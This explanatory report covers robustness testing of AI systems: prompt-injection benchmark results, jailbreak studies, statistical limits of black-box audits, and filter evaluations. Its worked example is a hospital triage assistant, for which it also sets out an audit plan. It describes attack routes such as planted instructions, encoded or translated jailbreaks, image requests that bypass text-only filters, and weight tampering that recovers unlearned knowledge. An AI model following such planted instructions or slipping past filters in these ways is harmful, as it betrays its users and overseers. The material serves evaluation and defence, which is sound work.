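In a prompt-injection test, the seed set is ordinary tasks with hostile instructions planted in the material the model must read. Scoring is often easier than in a jailbreak test because the tester knows what the model would do if it obeyed. If the planted text tells the clinic's sorter to file everything as urgent, a program can check whether it did. The tester also has to check that the model still does its ordinary job, since a system that ignored every document would also ignore the planted instructions.

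One current benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public attack competitions. TechFeed, a Japanese news site, reports that the company developed it with Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes, and that it contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Anthropic used it in the system card that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

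| Model | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 |

With one attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8, so allowing 15 attempts made success about ten times as likely. The comparison favours Anthropic's models by a wide margin, but Anthropic published it and reportedly helped to build the test. Outsiders can check developers' claims against a public tracker that Gray Swan (2026) launched in December. The tracker includes an injection benchmark, and Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself.

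Injection results also depend heavily on what the model is doing, so a single score for a model would hide a wide range. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

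Opus 5 did much better in Anthropic's browser tests, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of scenarios with a successful attack extends to 2.8%, and it applies only to scenarios like those Anthropic tested.

Developers also differ in which injection results they report. According to VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic gave results for Opus 4.8 in four kinds of use and for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 in one kind of use, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3 models. Readers can't tell from the companies' own documents whose model is safest.

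### Why one kind of robustness does not imply the other

Beyer and colleagues note that researchers use "robustness" both for a model's giving stable answers when the input changes slightly and for its resisting attempts to make it break its developer's rules. Doing well on AdvGLUE requires a model to understand altered text and answer as it would the original, while resisting a jailbreak requires it to recognise a disguised forbidden request and decline to answer.

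The ability to make sense of unusual text helps a model on AdvGLUE, but it can also make the model easier to jailbreak. In Chu and colleagues' tests, three attacks that encode or translate the request succeeded on 49% to 76% of questions with GPT-4, but on 13% to 18% with the much weaker Vicuna-7B, probably because Vicuna couldn't understand many of the disguised requests.

Refusal also depends on how much work the developer has put into safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, attributes most of the progress against jailbreaks to effort and investment rather than to models becoming more intelligent. More capable models tended to be more robust in a competition with Gray Swan, but this may be because the companies with the best models also spend more on safeguards. The hundredfold difference in price on FAR.AI's leaderboard supports the speaker's view, since all four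 models there are from leading developers.

Resistance to jailbreaks also doesn't imply a high score on AdvGLUE. A model that refuses anything suspicious will resist many jailbreaks, but on AdvGLUE every refusal counts as a wrong answer.

The few studies that tested the same models on both text classification and jailbreaks found that a model can do better than another on one and worse on the other. *DecodingTrust* found GPT-4 more accurate than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE but more vulnerable to jailbreaking prompts, possibly because it follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. Among Liu and colleagues' three versions of GPT-3.5, the worst at classifying text was the best at resisting jailbreaks. These comparisons cover too few models to show how the two abilities are generally related. Running AdvGLUE on the 39 systems that MLCommons has already tested for jailbreaks would give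 a much better estimate.

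## What a black-box audit can support in a deployment decision

Suppose a hospital wants to use a triage assistant that files patients' messages as urgent or routine, and an auditor has tested it through its ordinary interface. If changing one letter in an urgent message made the assistant file it as routine, the auditor has found a weakness that anyone can confirm by repeating the test. If the auditor found no failures, the hospital has learned less, and how much it has learned depends on how the auditor chose the messages.

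### What zero failures can show

Suppose the auditor draws 300 urgent messages at random from the hospital's archive and the assistant files them all correctly. If the assistant missed 1% of such messages, it would have a 4.9% chance of filing all 300 correctly ($0.99^{300}$). The auditor can therefore put the miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, after $n$ random trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

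Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, reaches the same number from the other direction. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs in 1% of inputs, a tester needs $\ln(20)/0.01$, or about 300, random inputs. (The Clopper–Pearson limit given earlier for the same result, 1.2%, is higher because that interval is two-sided and allows only a 2.5% chance of error at its upper end.)

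A limit of 1% is not very reassuring, because a hospital that receives 100 urgent messages a day could still miss one emergency every day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 urgent messages, which would take ten months to collect. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), systems that can cause severe harm typically have to be shown to have failure probabilities near one in a billion, and no known method can show this by black-box testing alone. By the rule of three, it would take three billion trials. Triage nurses surely make mistakes more often than once in a billion messages, so the hospital would do better to compare the assistant's error rate with that of its current triage.

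The limit also holds only for messages drawn the same way as the test messages. Suppose one archived message in 1,000 is in Polish, but at the hospital's new site it will be one in five. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no Polish message. In that case, an assistant that misfiles every Polish message gets the same test results as one that never errs. Srivastava proves a lower limit on how wrong any estimate from such a sample must be on average, in the worst case:

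$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m = \frac{0.2 \times 1}{4} \times 0.999^{300} \approx 0.037$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of troublesome inputs in the test, $\delta$ is their share in use, $m$ is the number of test inputs and $L$ is how much more often the system fails on the troublesome inputs. No analysis of the 300 results can guarantee an average error below 3.7 percentage points. An auditor who knows about the new site can avoid the problem by collecting Polish messages, but nobody can do this for a difference they haven't thought of.

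Attackers look for messages that make the model fail rather than choosing messages at random. When a search finds no failures, the rule of three limits only the success rate of that search. If PromptAttack fails on all 300 randomly chosen messages, its success rate on similar messages is probably below 1%, but another attack may do far better, as Sultana and colleagues found with GPT-4o.

### The dispute over black-box access

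Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than query access. Their main point is that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't guarantee that there are none without further assumptions. They add that black-box auditors can't study an input filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. When a test does find a failure, the developer can do little with the result beyond training on the failing examples.

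With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to find failures faster, study the model's internal activations, and retrain it to check for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data, and the developer's own test results. They suggest ways to protect trade secrets, such as letting auditors work at the developer's offices or run white-box tools remotely without receiving the weights.

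In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a working auditor argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding out where is the engineers' job. An auditor also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find fixable ones. The writer also rejects the claim that black-box testers guess which inputs to use, because real audits use all available historical data and examine how a system treated actual people.

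Historical data works very well for measuring discrimination or ordinary errors. It is much less useful against attackers, whose next message may not resemble any earlier one, and a new product has no historical data. Dividing the work between auditor and engineer is reasonable, but a hospital deciding whether to launch also needs to know whether a fix removed the weakness itself or only the examples the auditor found.

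*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) makes a stronger case for black-box access as a minimum. The same training data or model design can produce models that behave differently, so inspecting the data or design can't establish how the finished product behaves. Queries test the product itself, and the same audit works on products from different developers. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights can also inspect every part. Most buyers and outside attackers have black-box access too, so an attacker could also find a failure that the audit uncovers.

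Black-box results are certain to reflect how a system would behave in practice only if the settings, surrounding software and model version are the same in the test as in use. Calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" without that condition goes too far.

Casper and colleagues accept that queries can expose failures, and Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always sufficient. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes a similar position, with black-box access as the minimum and deeper access for high-stakes questions. The two sides disagree mostly about what an audit is for. Queries may be enough to reject a product or compare two products, but they cannot support a claim that no serious failure exists.

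### What one white-box study adds

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much input tests can miss. They used eight methods to train 64 versions of Llama-3-8B to forget hazardous biology, and added one version that other researchers had released. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the model's input and six that tampered with its weights or internal activations.

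One of the best versions answered 26% of the questions correctly on a four-option biology test, about what guessing would get. The strongest input attack raised its score only to 28%, which by itself would suggest that the knowledge was gone. The strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. In 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two retraining methods recovered at least as much as the best input attack.

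Tampering results also helped predict how badly a model would do under the worst input attack, but only modestly. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Two of the five input attacks used gradients, so a tester with only black-box access might have found even less.

All the models came from one family. Recovering hidden knowledge from a model is also a different problem from finding typos that make it misread a message. Patients can't retrain a hospital's model, so a failure that appears only after retraining doesn't show that any message could cause it. These results support giving regulators access to models with dangerous knowledge more strongly than they support giving a hospital the weights of its triage assistant. The hospital would probably gain more from seeing the probability of each label, which makes it much easier to search for harmful edits,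 and from a log of what each part of the system did.

### Testing the system the hospital will use

A patient's message passes through several components besides the model. Software adds the hospital's instruction and may retrieve the patient's record or a treatment guideline. Filters can block the message or the reply, and a nurse may review the result. A typo in a drug name might not confuse the model but could cause the software to retrieve the wrong guideline, which a test of the model alone would miss. Such a test would also overstate the effect of typos if a spelling corrector removes them before they reach the model.

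Xiao and colleagues make a related point about prompts, arguing that separate tests of the instruction and the examples miss the ways they interact.

Filters can also make a system's safety hard to attribute. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put filters in front of models and counted how many refusals of harmful requests came from each. In one test, they presented the requests as images instead of text. A system with an image-reading filter refused all 100 requests, and the filter blocked 99 of them. A system with a text-only filter refused 91, but the filter blocked none, so the model itself refused all 91.

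If a buyer switched to a less cautious model, the text-only filter would offer no protection against requests in images. A buyer who saw only the totals would miss this and think both filters worked. Zhang and colleagues found the same lack of protection with another model, which complied with about 60% of the image requests with or without a text-only filter. These tests measured refusals, but a hospital whose patients send photographs of handwritten notes should check which of its components can read the notes.

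The way testers set up a filter can also inflate its results. When Zhang and colleagues tested a filter on disguised requests, it blocked 28 to 30 of 100 if they gave it only the disguised text, but 98 if they gave it the plain request behind the disguise. No filter in real use has the plain request, so the hospital should send every test message through the same interface that patients use.

Human review can reduce harm, but only if the reviewer sees the errors. Suppose the assistant files 4% of altered urgent messages as routine. If a nurse reads every routine message and catches 80% of these errors, the rate falls to 0.8%. If the nurse reads only messages that the assistant marks as doubtful, and it marks none of the misfiled ones, the rate stays at 4%. The hospital can estimate the share of errors nurses catch by running a simulation that mixes 60 misfiled messages into an ordinary queue.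 If nurses catch 48 of them, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about ten points.

### Rate limits and hidden updates

At 60 calls a minute, running the PromptAttack ensemble on 500 messages takes less than three hours, but a hard-label search with 1,000 queries per message takes nearly six days. If the provider updates the model during the search, the results will come from two different versions. The provider may also block an account that sends hundreds of near-identical messages.

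The auditor can check for model updates by sending the same 50 control messages at the start and end of every session. If an update changes the answers to 5% of messages, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 answers will change. Answers can also vary without an update, so the auditor first needs to send the control messages several times on one day to see how much variation is normal.

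The hospital can deal with some of these problems in its contract. It should ask for a dated model version, notice of changes, a higher rate limit during the audit, and control over settings such as temperature and reasoning effort. It should also ask the supplier not to train on the test messages. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers often decline to guarantee this. If the supplier declines, the hospital will need new messages for the next audit.

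### What the law asks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it does not specify a test or a passing score.

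The EU AI Act classifies emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Under Article 13, the instructions for such a system must state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider tested, so a hospital will be able to ask for them. A hospital that builds its own assistant on a commercial model and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider and takes on those duties.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Omnibus, an amending law, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An assistant that is also a medical device might fall into both groups, so the hospital should ask the supplier which date it is working to.

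Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, were still drafting them in November 2025, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the duties. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, but only after the EU's Official Journal has listed it. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, available since 2023, covers mathematical proofs of a neural network's robustness. These proofs generally require the weights, and the standard sets no pass mark either.

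The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance for medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists model evasion among the threats that manufacturers should consider. It does not set an adversarial benchmark or a maximum attack success rate, and such guidance is not binding.

A more specific law can still leave out something important. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software and lists the figures the auditor must calculate. Cen and Alur point out that the law doesn't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. For now, a hospital has to choose its own robustness tests and limits, and be able to justify them.

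### An audit plan for a triage assistant

The plan below is for a hospital that receives 2,000 messages a day, about 100 of them urgent. The numbers are illustrative, and the hospital's clinicians would have to set the limits.

| Part | Choice |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | Patients who make typos, write in a second language or paste in text from elsewhere; patients who try different wordings to be seen sooner; staff who reword the instruction |
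| Seed cases | 628 urgent messages drawn at random from the past year, plus 200 other urgent messages and 100 routine ones to alter |
| Generators | Nurses, a language model from another developer, a search guided by stated confidence, reworded instructions and planted instructions |
| Label check | Two nurses label each message independently, without seeing the original or the assistant's answer |
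| Budget | About 39,000 calls and 43 hours of nurses' time |
| Metric | Missed emergencies before and after human review, with false alarms and refusals counted separately |
| Stopping rule | Random test: run all 628 and allow at most two misses. Search: stop at 100 calls per message or at the first failure that nurses confirm |
| Retest trigger | A new model version; a change to the instruction, documents or filters; changed answers to the control messages; a missed emergency in use |

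The random test measures ordinary performance, so the 628 messages stay as patients wrote them. With two misses in 628, the miss rate is still below 1% with 95% confidence. A test of 300 messages with no misses allowed would establish the same limit, but it would reject too many good systems. An assistant that misses only 0.2% of urgent messages would fail the shorter test 45% of the time and the longer one 13%.

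The hospital must fix the number of messages in advance. Suppose it starts with 299 and, if it sees one miss, extends the test to 473, where a single miss would also meet the limit. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1% then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise that chance.

The archive may also omit urgent messages that staff wrongly filed as routine. The hospital can look for these among "routine" messages whose senders came to the emergency department within two days.

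For the adversarial part, nurses write five realistic variants of each of the 300 seed messages, and the language model writes nine more of each. The guided search, run only on the 200 urgent messages, takes up to 20,000 calls. It needs a test copy of the assistant that outputs confidence scores, so the auditor must repeat every apparent failure on the real system. Testing 30 rewordings of the instruction on the seed messages takes another 9,000 calls. The rest of the budget covers the random test, planted instructions, repeats of unaltered messages, control messages and 100 edits that change the right answer, such as "2 tablets" to "20 tablets". At 60 calls a minute, the whole test takes about 11 hours.

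The nurses' 43 hours are based on one minute per label. The nurses label all 928 original messages and the 100 edits meant to change the answer. They also check the altered messages that seem to have fooled the assistant, perhaps 150 of them, and a random 100 of the altered messages that did not.

Suppose the assistant misses one of the 628 random messages, and the auditor finds confirmed failures on 24 of the 200 urgent seeds. The hospital should ask how easily each failure could happen in use. If 18 took dozens of guided attempts and six came from single typos that nurses wrote, the six are more urgent to fix, because patients will make such typos by accident. The hospital could delay the launch until the supplier has fixed them, then test new typos of the same kind to see whether the fix works beyond the original six. Alternatively, it could start in one department and have a nurse promptly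 read every message filed as routine. That would save less time but produce a record of real errors, including kinds nobody had thought to test.
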